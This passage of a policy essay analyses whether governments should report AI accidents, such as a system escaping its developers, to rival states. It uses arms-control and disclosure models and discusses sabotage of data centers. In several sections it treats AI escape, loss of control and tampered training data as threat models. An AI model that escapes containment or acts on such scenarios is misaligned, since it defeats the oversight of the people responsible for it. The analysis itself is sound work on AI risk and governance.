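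Mazarr's strategy is also less open than it first appears. He would hide, disperse and harden parts of the American AI industry so that nobody could disable it in a single attack. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see some kinds of hardening as a drastic escalation. If a state followed Mazarr's advice and then had an accident in a concealed facility, it would have to reveal the facility to report the accident fully, and its rival might not believe the concealment had been purely defensive.

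### How openness can expose a state to attack

The passage on AI inspectors in *Superintelligence Strategy* cites *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), in which Coe and Vaynman ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when an agreement would save both sides a great deal of money. They argue that the inspections needed to verify an agreement can reveal too much. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look.

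They build a mathematical model with two states, called here the builder, which might secretly develop a weapon, and the watcher, which wants to prevent that. It works as follows:

1. Without an agreement, the builder arms, and the watcher may respond by arming too or by attacking. Either response is costly, so an agreement could leave both better off.
2. The builder will keep an agreement only if the watcher is likely enough to catch it cheating. Let τ be the probability that the watcher detects an attempt to arm. It must reach some minimum, τ_min, which is higher when cheating would be quick or would bring a large advantage.
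3. If the watcher's spies and satellites already achieve τ_min, the two states can make an agreement without inspections.
4. If they do not, the builder has to open up, for example by admitting inspectors or volunteering information. This raises τ.
5. The same openness may reveal other things, such as weak points in the builder's defenses or officials whom spies could recruit. An attack on the builder becomes more attractive as a result.
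6. Above some level, τ_max, the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The builder can foresee this and refuses to open up that far.

An agreement is possible only if τ_min is no greater than τ_max. Suppose that the watcher needs a 70% chance of catching a cheat, but that openness becomes dangerous to the builder once the chance reaches 50%. No level of inspection will satisfy both states. If the danger began only at 85%, anything from 70% to 85% would do. (These percentages are illustrative.)

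In the model, if inspection revealed only whether the builder was cheating, the two states could always find an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. An AI inspector that issued only a verdict would therefore be very useful, because it would raise the chance of detection without telling the watcher where to strike. But the builder would have to trust that the inspector was not a spy, and the watcher would have to trust that the builder had not fooled the inspector.

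Coe and Vaynman's most relevant case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue it did so because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that the programs were continuing. They relied almost entirely on presumption, because they knew Iraq had been good at hiding things. The United States invaded in 2003. Threats had gotten inspectors into Iraq, which fits the leverage argument, but they also gave Iraq a reason to stop the inspectors from seeing enough to clear it.

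The trade-off is likely to be severe for AI. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse for capabilities that are small, quick to build or similar to something civilian, which they say makes cyber weapons harder to limit than warships. The trade-off also depends on what other secrets the inspected sites hold. They expect less danger where civilian firms own the sites and a free press covers the country, which favors the United States over China. But the American advantage may be shrinking. Patell and Guest report that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have received government awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI, so an inspector at one of these companies might also see military work.

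The trade-off can also change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that agreement can become possible when domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, creates uncertainty. Some states that had expected to be deceived then take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports, like inspections, as a form of openness, and they warn that reports may let readers infer things the state did not mean to disclose. An accident report supports many such inferences. A government that says its engineers took six hours to stop an escaped system reveals how quickly it detects trouble, and if it explains the route the system took, it also reveals which defenses failed.

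Accident reports may be riskier than the model implies. Coe and Vaynman assume that the watcher sometimes misses cheating but never sees cheating where there is none. But an AI accident can easily look like cheating when there is none, especially in a laboratory that has already automated part of its research.

### An inspection can clear a project, but an accident report cannot

The debate over the doctrine leaves implicit an important difference between inspections and accident reports. An inspection can make the host safer, for example if inspectors find that a suspicious data center only runs consumer services. A government reporting an accident has to admit that at least one system caused harm or escaped its limits, and can at best persuade its rival that the accident was small and is over.

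US lawmakers already treat independent audits and incident reporting as separate duties. Buie-Moltz reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, includes both for developers of advanced AI.

A rival also has different reasons to believe each of them. Every government would like others to think that its projects are harmless, so a rival has little reason to believe a claim of harmlessness until somebody checks it. Few governments would invent an embarrassing accident. Patell and Guest write that a state can make itself believed through costly signals, which are acts that burden or harm the state that takes them, such as mobilizing troops in a crisis. Admitting an accident seems to qualify. The rival can therefore believe the bad news without an inspection, but it will have more doubt about the reassuring parts, such as the claim that the engineers found every copy.

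The arguments for inspection apply unevenly to accident reports, and the argument from leverage applies least well. When a state demands access to a data center, both sides know that the building exists, and a refusal is visible. An accident may be known only to the country where it happened, so other countries may not notice that it went unreported. The threat of sabotage can force an explanation once a rival suspects something, but it cannot force a country to report an accident that no one else suspects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) finds that systems for reporting harmful events may work better when those who report share an interest in doing so, or when they have incentives such as a safe harbor, which is a promise not to punish those who come forward. A threat to disable any project that looks too risky may instead discourage reporting, because admitting an accident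 could make the project a target.

The argument about **ordinary services** applies better to admitting accidents, though not for every project. If a government reports that a banking system failed and explains how, its rival can stop worrying about that system. If it reports that an experimental model escaped from a particular laboratory, it eases suspicion of its other laboratories by directing attention to that one. The report may reduce the country's risk of indiscriminate sabotage but increase the risk to the project that had the accident.

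AI inspectors would be more useful after the report than as part of it. The rival's remaining questions might be narrow, such as whether the developers have stopped the training run or deleted the escaped model. An inspector could perhaps answer them without disclosing the code, but it could not detect copies on servers it had not examined. The two governments would also have to agree on what it should look for, and they would find little guidance in existing practice. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

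The reward for opening up is also weaker for an accident report. Passing an inspection benefits a state immediately, because its rival has one less reason to attack, while reporting an accident hurts the state first and helps it later, if at all. The state might get help containing the damage, or a reputation for honesty that makes its next claim more believable. Regular inspections would strengthen the case for reporting, since a rival that already had access to the project could check the reassuring parts of the report. Inspectors might also discover an accident that the government had concealed, which would look much worse than one it had reported.

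### Proposals that deal with reporting directly

Most work on incident reporting has come from people concerned with safety and has developed separately from the argument about deterrence. *Signals in the Noise* calls for mandatory reporting of AI incidents, modeled on aviation and nuclear safety, and for international coordination on disclosure standards. Rivals can share reports of aviation accidents fairly comfortably because a faulty airliner does not suggest that its maker is about to dominate the world, whereas an accident at a leading AI laboratory might suggest this about the laboratory.

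*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests a procedure for deciding which incidents deserve an international response by applying it to ten past cases. The procedure escalates a Russian-linked campaign in which more than 280 websites planted propaganda for AI systems to learn from. Investigators had uncovered that campaign through intelligence work, journalism and audits of chatbots, without data from the AI systems. The procedure excludes the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, because military AI is outside its scope. This exclusion probably makes the procedure easier for governments to accept, but an accident in a military project, which a rival would have most reason to fear, would have to be handled through another channel.

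The clearest alternative to the doctrine's threat is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, credible information about dangerous AI activities can lead to a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. Whistleblowers who supply such information are also protected. A government's own accident report would presumably count as credible information, so a member state could expect its admission to lead to an inspection first. The inspectors would still learn things that could help an attacker, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would apply to these inspections too.

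## When would admitting an accident make an attack more likely than hiding it?

Inspectors who follow up an accident report will ask how the system got out, where it had been running and who noticed. Honest answers could reassure a rival, but they could also help it plan an attack. The effect of an admission depends on what it reveals, how suspicious the rival already was, and whether the rival would have found out anyway.

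### What a rival learns from an admission

A rival can learn up to five things:

- How capable the system is. An agent that escaped by finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software has displayed a skill that its owner might have preferred to keep secret.
- How weak its safeguards are. Weak safeguards are a sign of danger, and they may also give the rival's hackers a way in.
- Where it runs. A full account of an escape is likely to identify the data center, and perhaps the outside companies that supply it with computing power.
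- How well the state detects failures. A saboteur could estimate from this how long an intruder would have.
- Whether the rival's own tampering worked. A rival that has secretly corrupted a project's training data may have no way to see the result. A report of strange behavior would supply it, and the government that sent the report might not realize this.

A short notice need not contain all of this. A one-sentence notice that a system escaped and that engineers have shut it down reveals something about capability and safeguards but not the location, and the rival will probably wonder why the location was left out.

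If a rival caused the accident by tampering, it may understand what happened better than the government reporting it. The rival knows that the malfunction is poor evidence of the developers' competence, so its fear of the project may barely change. But it has also learned that covert sabotage works, which makes a second attempt more attractive. It may instead worry that it helped set an uncontrolled system loose, and want to know much more.

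### A model of the rival's decision

A simple model can show how these pieces fit together. The one below comes from no published source and uses invented numbers, so it cannot estimate the real risk. Suppose that the rival attacks if

q × e × L > k

Here q is the rival's belief, expressed as a probability, that the project is dangerous. The share of the danger that an attack would remove is e, the loss the rival fears is L, and the cost of attacking, including any retaliation, is k. (The letters q and L had other meanings in the earlier formula for a rival's expected harm.)

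If L is 100, e is 0.5 and k is 10, an attack spares the rival an expected loss of 50q. The rival loses 10 by attacking, so it gains from an attack only when q is above 0.20.

Suppose the rival starts with q = 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9 that the project is dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the project is dangerous divided by its probability if the project is harmless. If a bare admission is three times as likely to come from a dangerous project as from a harmless one, the odds become 3 to 9, and q rises to 0.25. If the government also proves that it has contained the system, and such proof is half as likely to come from a dangerous project as from a harmless one, the odds fall to 1.5 to 9, and q is about 0.14.

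| What the rival learns | Likelihood ratio | Belief q | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.10 | No |
| A bare admission | 3 | 0.25 | Yes |
| An admission with proof of containment | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.14 | No |
| An accident that the government concealed | 6 | 0.40 | Yes |

The ratio of 6 for a concealed accident is the product of 3 for the accident and 2 for its concealment. The 2 reflects an assumption that a government with a dangerous project is twice as likely to hide an accident as one with a harmless project. That may be wrong, since governments also hide things out of habit or embarrassment. If both kinds of government hid accidents equally often, the 2 would become 1, and discovering the concealment would leave q at 0.25, the same as after a bare admission.

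The effect of the news depends heavily on how suspicious the rival already was. With these numbers, a bare admission changes its decision only if q was between about 0.08 and 0.20 beforehand. A more trusting rival would stay below the threshold after the news, and a more suspicious one would have attacked already. Proof of containment narrows the range to 0.14 to 0.20, while the discovery of a concealed accident widens it to 0.04 to 0.20. A government should therefore worry most about admitting an accident to a rival that is already close to attacking.

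An admission could also change terms other than q. Suppose the proof of containment includes a plan of the data center, which raises e from 0.5 to 0.8. The threshold falls to 0.125 (10/80), so the rival now attacks at q = 0.14. The proof makes the project look safer but also makes it easier to hit, an example of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. News that the system was unexpectedly capable could also lower the threshold by raising L.

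If the system has already spread to servers around the world, attacking the data center might remove only a tenth of the danger (e = 0.1). The threshold then rises to 1.0 (10/10), so no belief below certainty justifies an attack. Admitting that the system has spread could therefore be safer than admitting that it is still in one building, even though the news is much worse.

The threshold is lower for attacks that do less harm to the attacker. If the rival loses only 2 by sabotaging covertly, and e is again 0.5, the threshold is 0.04, and a rival that starts at 0.10 is sabotaging the project before it hears of any accident. Root (2026) reaches a similar result with a different game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND. In that game, the United States and China would get the most economic growth from cooperating, but they end up sabotaging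 each other if they play only one round. If the real contest resembles this, an admission could hardly cause covert sabotage, though it might still lead to something worse.

### When does silence pay?

The government that had the accident must also weigh admission against silence. Suppose that an attack would do it 50 units of harm, and that an admission would do it 5, through embarrassment and lost secrets, even if the rival does nothing. Silence does no harm unless the rival discovers the accident, in which case, given the numbers in the table, the rival attacks. If d is the chance of discovery, the expected harm from silence is 50d.

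A government that can prove containment can admit the accident safely, with an expected loss of 5. The expected loss from silence is 50d, where d is the chance of discovery, so silence is better only if that chance is below 10%. If the government can admit the accident but not prove containment, and the admission is sure to draw an attack, the expected loss from admitting rises to 55. Silence is then always better, because its expected loss is at most 50 even if discovery is certain.

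Most governments would be somewhere in between, because they would not know the rival's threshold. If a is the chance that an admission draws an attack, the expected loss from admitting the accident is 5 + 50a, and silence is the better choice when d, the chance of discovery, is less than 0.10 + a. A government that expects a 30% chance of attack after an admission should therefore keep quiet unless it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40%.

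A government might easily underestimate d by thinking only about the next few days. A secret with a 2% chance of leaking each month has about an 11% chance of leaking within six months and about a 22% chance within a year. But an accident that the rival discovers years later may no longer alarm it, especially if the system has been harmless since.

This calculation leaves out any benefit of an admission. If the rival's engineers could help find the missing copies, and that help was worth more than 5, the government would gain from a safe admission whatever the chance of discovery. The calculation also leaves out harm to other countries, which a government worried about its own data centers might ignore too.

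The model's result is also bad for the rival. If other governments expect it to attack after any bare admission, they will never send one, and it will have to learn of accidents from its spies or from strange traffic in its own networks. It would know more if others trusted it to hear them out before deciding whether to attack. But a promise to do so is hard to believe, because an attack will look worthwhile to the rival once the news arrives.

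### Does a rival treat silence as bad news?

In the model, a rival that heard nothing kept its belief at 0.10. In some circumstances, though, silence should make a rival more suspicious, because it would expect a government with reassuring facts to share them.

Economists worked out this argument for sellers who know more about their goods than their customers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller offering a closed box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. A customer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six" must mean exactly six. The seller can foresee this and so reports the true number.

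The same reasoning applies to an AI accident if the rival already knows that one occurred. Suppose a leak has revealed an accident, and the rival thinks it equally likely to have been mild, moderate or severe. If the rival knew the severity, it would put the probability of danger at 0.05 for a mild accident, 0.15 for a moderate one and 0.40 for a severe one. If every government kept quiet, the rival would use the average, 0.20. But a government with a mild accident would do better to prove it and lower the rival's estimate to 0.05. The rival would then take silence to mean a moderate or severe accident, with an average of 0.275, so a government with a moderate accident would want to prove that too. At the end of this process, which economists call unraveling, only a government with a severe accident would have no reason to speak, and the rival would respond to silence with an estimate of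 0.40.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gets the same result with a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes the worst about anything missing. If the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A rival would probably read a government's two-paragraph notice in the same way.

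These results depend on strict conditions. Grossman assumes that customers can check the seller's claims afterwards at almost no cost. A claim that engineers shut down a data center at 4 a.m. might meet that condition, but a claim that they found every copy of an escaped system would not. The second claim is more like one in Grossman's example, where a doctor says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world."

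The customer must also know that the seller has something to tell. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in his model can detect when the seller is concealing information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts. In his theory, investors do not know whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the idea and finds that this uncertainty leads to only partial disclosure, because managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

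Most AI accidents are probably closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a foreign project had a serious accident this year, and that the government would report half of such accidents. After a year of silence, the rival's estimate falls to about 5% (0.05/0.95), so the rival is mildly reassured. Silence hides an accident less well as accidents become more common. If the rival had started at 80%, a silent year would still leave the estimate at 67% (0.40/0.60).

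Dye's theory fits AI badly in one respect. A manager who has no forecast to disclose is not necessarily worse than other managers. But a government may say nothing about an accident because its engineers have not noticed it, and an unnoticed escape could be more dangerous than one the government has contained and hidden. A rival that doubts the government's monitoring might therefore find its silence alarming even if it is sure the government is not hiding anything.

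Partial disclosure would also give rivals a biased sample of accidents, because governments would tend to report the ones they had handled well and conceal the rest. A rival that understood this would not conclude from a series of such reports that all accidents are handled well.

Experiments suggest that people are less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple laboratory game in which one player could disclose or withhold information and another had to respond. Players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many of the responding players were not skeptical enough of undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information expected this, and on average their expectations were accurate.

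Governments seldom get that kind of feedback, because they never learn of a well-hidden foreign accident. But suspicion is part of an intelligence analyst's job, and the American agencies that presumed Iraq was still hiding weapons in 2002 made the opposite mistake from Jin and colleagues' players. The experiment gives some reason to think silence could work against an inattentive rival, but much less reason to rely on it during a crisis.

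*Silence is Safest* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of research on company disclosure, offers another reason to keep quiet. A sender that dislikes risk and does not know what the audience wants may stay silent if silence makes the outcome less variable. Uncertainty about the audience would not stop unraveling on its own, because senders could still be ranked by what they expected to gain from speaking. A government that has had an accident could likewise stay silent if it dislikes risk and does not know whether its rival is more afraid of domination or of runaway AI.

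The argument works only if silence is the safer choice, and for AI accidents it often isn't. In the model above, a government loses 5 for certain if it makes a safe admission, and either nothing or 50 if it stays silent. A cautious government that could prove containment would therefore admit the accident even if the chance of discovery were somewhat below 10%.

### An escaped agent can look like an attack

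If an escaped system breaks into a rival's networks, the rival may mistake this for a deliberate attack and hit back.

This route to conflict is separate from the one in the model. A rival that believes it is under attack will want to stop or punish the attacker, whether or not it thinks the AI project is dangerous. Proof that the laboratory has contained the system would help only if the rival also accepted that nobody had sent it deliberately.

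An early notice is probably much more believable than a late one. Suppose the rival thinks that nine in ten intrusions of this kind are deliberate. A deliberate attacker would rarely warn its target, say 2% of the time, while a government with a genuine accident might do so half the time. A warning that arrives before the rival has noticed anything would then cut the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 90% to about 26%. Once the rival has found the intruder and complained, a claim of accident is worth far less, because a guilty government might make it too. If guilty governments made the claim 40% of the time and innocent ones 80%, the chance would fall only to 82%. (All these figures are invented.)

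The rival cannot accept every claim that an escaped agent was responsible, because other governments could then launch real attacks and use the same excuse. It would want technical evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a log of what it did. That evidence would reveal more about the system, so the same documents could make the rival less likely to attack by accident but more likely to attack deliberately.

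Silence is an especially bad choice here because the rival already holds much of the evidence. If it has a 60% chance of finding the intruder and tracing it to its source, the expected loss from silence is 30, using the earlier numbers, compared with 5 for a safe admission.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft on races to deploy risky technologies, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) note that the Cold War came close to nuclear war many times when American or Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported an attack. They add that an AI system analyzing intelligence could wrongly conclude that another state was about to attack and recommend striking first. If both sides used such systems, the systems might react to each other in ways that neither government expected. An unexplained intrusion is the kind of evidence that could trigger such a reaction.

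No Cold War false alarm led to nuclear war, so a mistaken warning does not make an attack inevitable. But Geist and Lohn, whom the draft quotes, argue that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. Governments have little experience telling an escaped AI agent from a foreign intelligence service, and they may have to learn during an intrusion.

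### How an admission could change the race

A rival might respond to an admission by speeding up its own project instead of attacking. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model how two states behave in a race to build a powerful and dangerous technology, depending on what they know about each other. Their model works as follows:

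1. Each state has a research capability, x, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is x − s.
3. The state that performs better is more likely to win. State 1 wins with probability exp(m(x₁ − s₁)) / [exp(m(x₁ − s₁)) + exp(m(x₂ − s₂))]. The number m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and if m is very large, a tiny lead settles it.
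4. The winner puts the technology to use. This succeeds with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally.
5. Winning successfully is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's successful win is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At η = 1, a state would find its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu and his coauthors compare a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public. Making capabilities public can reduce the danger if the states learn that they are far apart, since the leader can be careful and still win, but it can increase the danger if they learn that they are close, since both then cut corners.

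The effect is easiest to see when m is extremely large. The leader then wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, and so a 50% chance of disaster. Reducing the lead to 0.09 lowers the safety level to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

Whether secrecy is safer on average depends on how decisive the race is (m). In the main simulation (μ = 1.44, η = 0.9), public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. When luck matters more, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners and soon become more careful, but a state that privately knows it is weak may keep taking risks. In the model, a race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one with private information.

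The model covers any news about capability, including news from an accident report. A report that revealed an unexpectedly close race could push both sides to cut corners, while evidence of a wide gap might slow them down. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive in their early stages, when nobody knows which research will pay off, so openness about accidents should be safest then. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that AI systems designing their successors could turn a short lead into a long one, the last stage of a race to superintelligence would be highly decisive. An admission at that stage could be more dangerous, although nobody knows how to measure decisiveness, the model's m, for AI.

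The authors illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, so an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik had the opposite effect. It revealed that the Soviet space program was further along than President Eisenhower had thought, and he pursued the American program with more urgency. These cases fit the model, but the authors chose them as illustrations, and neither involves an admitted accident.

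In an extension of the model, a state that minds disasters less takes more risks, and its rival takes more risks in response. This suggests that admitting an accident could help. If the report shows that a government was frightened and has slowed down, its rival may feel able to slow down too, provided it has evidence of the slowdown beyond the report.

The model can't settle whether a state should admit an accident, because Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that the states' knowledge is fixed from the start and leave voluntary disclosure to future research. Neither state in the model can attack the other. The closest result they cite on attacks comes from Bas and Coe's 2016 model of nuclear programs, in which a strong state receives unreliable information about a weaker state's progress. The estimated time until the weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of the program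 does. By analogy, an accident report would be most dangerous if it convinced a rival that much less time remained than the rival had thought.

Accident reports may also teach a rival how to avoid the same failure. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can increase the overall risk, because states may be tempted to deploy more powerful versions of the technology. In their model, this is less likely between bitter enemies, who are already willing to take large risks. A government could therefore do more good by explaining how its system escaped to an enemy than to a mild competitor, provided the enemy does not use the explanation to attack.

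Two RAND models suggest how an accident might encourage cooperation. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries racing to build AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. Each can proceed normally or accelerate by paying less attention to risk. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, but cooperation becomes more stable when the risks seem greater. The countries always have the same information, so neither has anything to admit. Still, Abraham and colleagues conclude that coordination needs "common knowledge of the global risks," and a hidden accident cannot contribute to that. In Root's later games, destabilizing weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the contest less stable, while dangers that both countries share,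 including misaligned AI, could create conditions for cooperation. Admitting an accident would therefore encourage cooperation if the rival took it as evidence of a shared danger, but not if the rival mainly saw a powerful new weapon.

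## Could a rival stop a dangerous AI project by attacking it, and would it dare?

The danger of admitting an accident depends partly on whether an attack would work. A rival gains little by bombing a data center if the developers can carry on elsewhere. Even if an attack would work, the rival may hold back for fear that a nuclear power will retaliate. The doctrine's proponents and critics disagree on both points. Nearly all of their arguments concern a state racing for dominance, so they need some adjustment to apply to a state that has had an accident.

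### How exposed are AI projects?

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are easy targets. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take a lot of time and effort and set them back in the race.

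This is true now but may not last. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that owners can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training to another site. Developers also depend less and less on a single location, and a determined enough military project might go underground.

A different objection, from David Abecassis's MIRI essay, is that sabotage would slow a project without ending it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before the run finished. They could then return to the last version they trusted and lose only the work done since. His example of physical damage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant but probably affected only 11% of those it could have. Abecassis expects AI hardware to be hard to attack this way because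 it comes in different makes and belongs to different organizations, and because operators could turn off the power once they noticed the attack.

As a rough calculation, suppose that training a model takes 12 months and its speed is proportional to the number of working chips. Losing 11% of the chips at the start would extend training to about 13.5 months (12/0.89). To extend it to 18 months, an attacker would have to destroy a third of the chips and prevent the developer from replacing them. If new chips took a year to arrive, even a modest attack could do lasting harm, so the fragile supply chain may be a greater weakness than the buildings.

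Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and AI work continued in both countries at a slower pace. He had not yet seen a scenario in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and the outcomes also depend on how effective the designers assume sabotage to be.

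In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that the threat was credible. As Mazarr later restated their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that computing power is currently very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

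These claims are compatible, because the number of targets depends on what the attacker wants to stop. Ending a whole country's AI work might require striking hundreds of sites, while disabling one project might require striking only a few. A rival that fears domination has to consider every leading laboratory in the country, since a second could continue the work if the first were destroyed. After an accident, the rival may be worried about only one system in one place. An attack is therefore more practical against a runaway system than against a national bid for dominance, as long as the system has not spread.

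A rival may be able to disrupt an AI project without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American models, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States could not trust them for military work. Such a claim would be easy to believe after an accident, because the government would already have a system that had misbehaved for reasons its engineers might not understand. The government could then spend months looking for tampering that never happened.

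*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a resilient AI ecosystem. A rival would gain less from attacking such an ecosystem, so admitting an accident would be safer. But a project with many sites and backups might be harder for its own operators to shut down quickly.

One step Delaney lists for making mutual assured AI malfunction work is to stop short of the strictest level of computer security, so that rivals could see into projects and disrupt them without resorting to missiles. But security weak enough to let foreign hackers in may also make it easier for an AI system to escape.

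### What would a delay achieve?

If an attack would only delay a project, threatening one may not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that halts its project is essentially no better off than one whose project a rival destroys, since both lose the program. A threatened state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on in defiance would have to spend heavily on protection even if nobody attacked it, which would leave less for research. They accept that the doctrine might not stop a determined state from pursuing superintelligence, but they think threats tied to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could still push it toward safer ones.

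Abecassis doubts that a delay is a large enough penalty for a state that sees world dominance within reach. He expects that a rival would also have to threaten punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and that this would greatly increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

How much a rival would gain from delaying a project depends on what it fears. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States, so setting the American project back by six months would have erased the lead. The same delay would do much less for a rival that feared an uncontrolled system, unless the developers used the time to find out what had gone wrong. If they simply restored an earlier version, as Abecassis expects them to after sabotage, it might well have the same fault as the one that escaped. They might also rebuild in a hurry and in secret, which would make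 another accident more likely.

Theft would be an even worse response to an accident. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the doctrine suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But a state that stole a model after hearing that its makers had lost control of it would have the same dangerous system.

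### Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that data centers are vulnerable, since a regional power was able to hit them.

The comparison with a Chinese or American attack is weak in other respects, though. Iran's targets were close by, in countries that have no nuclear weapons, and the fighting had already begun. A peacetime strike on an American laboratory would have to cross an ocean and would risk starting a war between nuclear powers. Amazon also rents its data centers' computing power to all sorts of customers, so the bombing of its centers in two countries is a poor test of whether strikes can stop a project to build superintelligence.

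War seems to change what leaders will consider. Delaney expects attacks on American soil to seem less outlandish if the United States and China are already fighting over Taiwan. By the same reasoning, an accident report that would cause only alarm in calmer times could be much more dangerous during a military crisis. A government could take more care at such a time over how it words a notice and who delivers it.

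### Would a rival risk a war?

Wildeford and Delaney think that threats to sabotage AI projects lack credibility mainly because the victim can retaliate. For example, they read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as a threat of nuclear retaliation for severe cyberattacks. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and they would have even less reason to attack if they doubted that the attack would work.

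Existing norms are another obstacle. Governments consider training an AI model legitimate, and most would be outraged by a missile strike on a data center, although cyberattacks are already common. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They point out that the idea of mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They also argue that the state bidding for total dominance is the aggressor and that sabotaging its project is self-defense.

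That justification fits an accident poorly. A government that reports an AI system's escape and shuts the system down is not trying to gain dominance by doing so. A rival could still claim to be defending itself against the system, because the doctrine treats loss of control as a separate threat.

Leaders would also want good evidence before they risked a war. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He and his colleagues warned that two states watching each other for an unclear signal could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". An official admission is better evidence than most intelligence, but it proves only that a system escaped. It is much weaker evidence of how close the project is to superintelligence, which a state afraid of domination would most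 want to know.

Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which could show the United States where the red lines are and leave time to negotiate. An accident makes such signals less reliable. Engineers already struggling with a misbehaving system could easily blame it for the effects of sabotage too. A rival might then conclude that the government had ignored its warning, and escalate.

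### When is a preventive attack most likely?

Burdette and Demelash use political science to build a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war. They apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low, though they find an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

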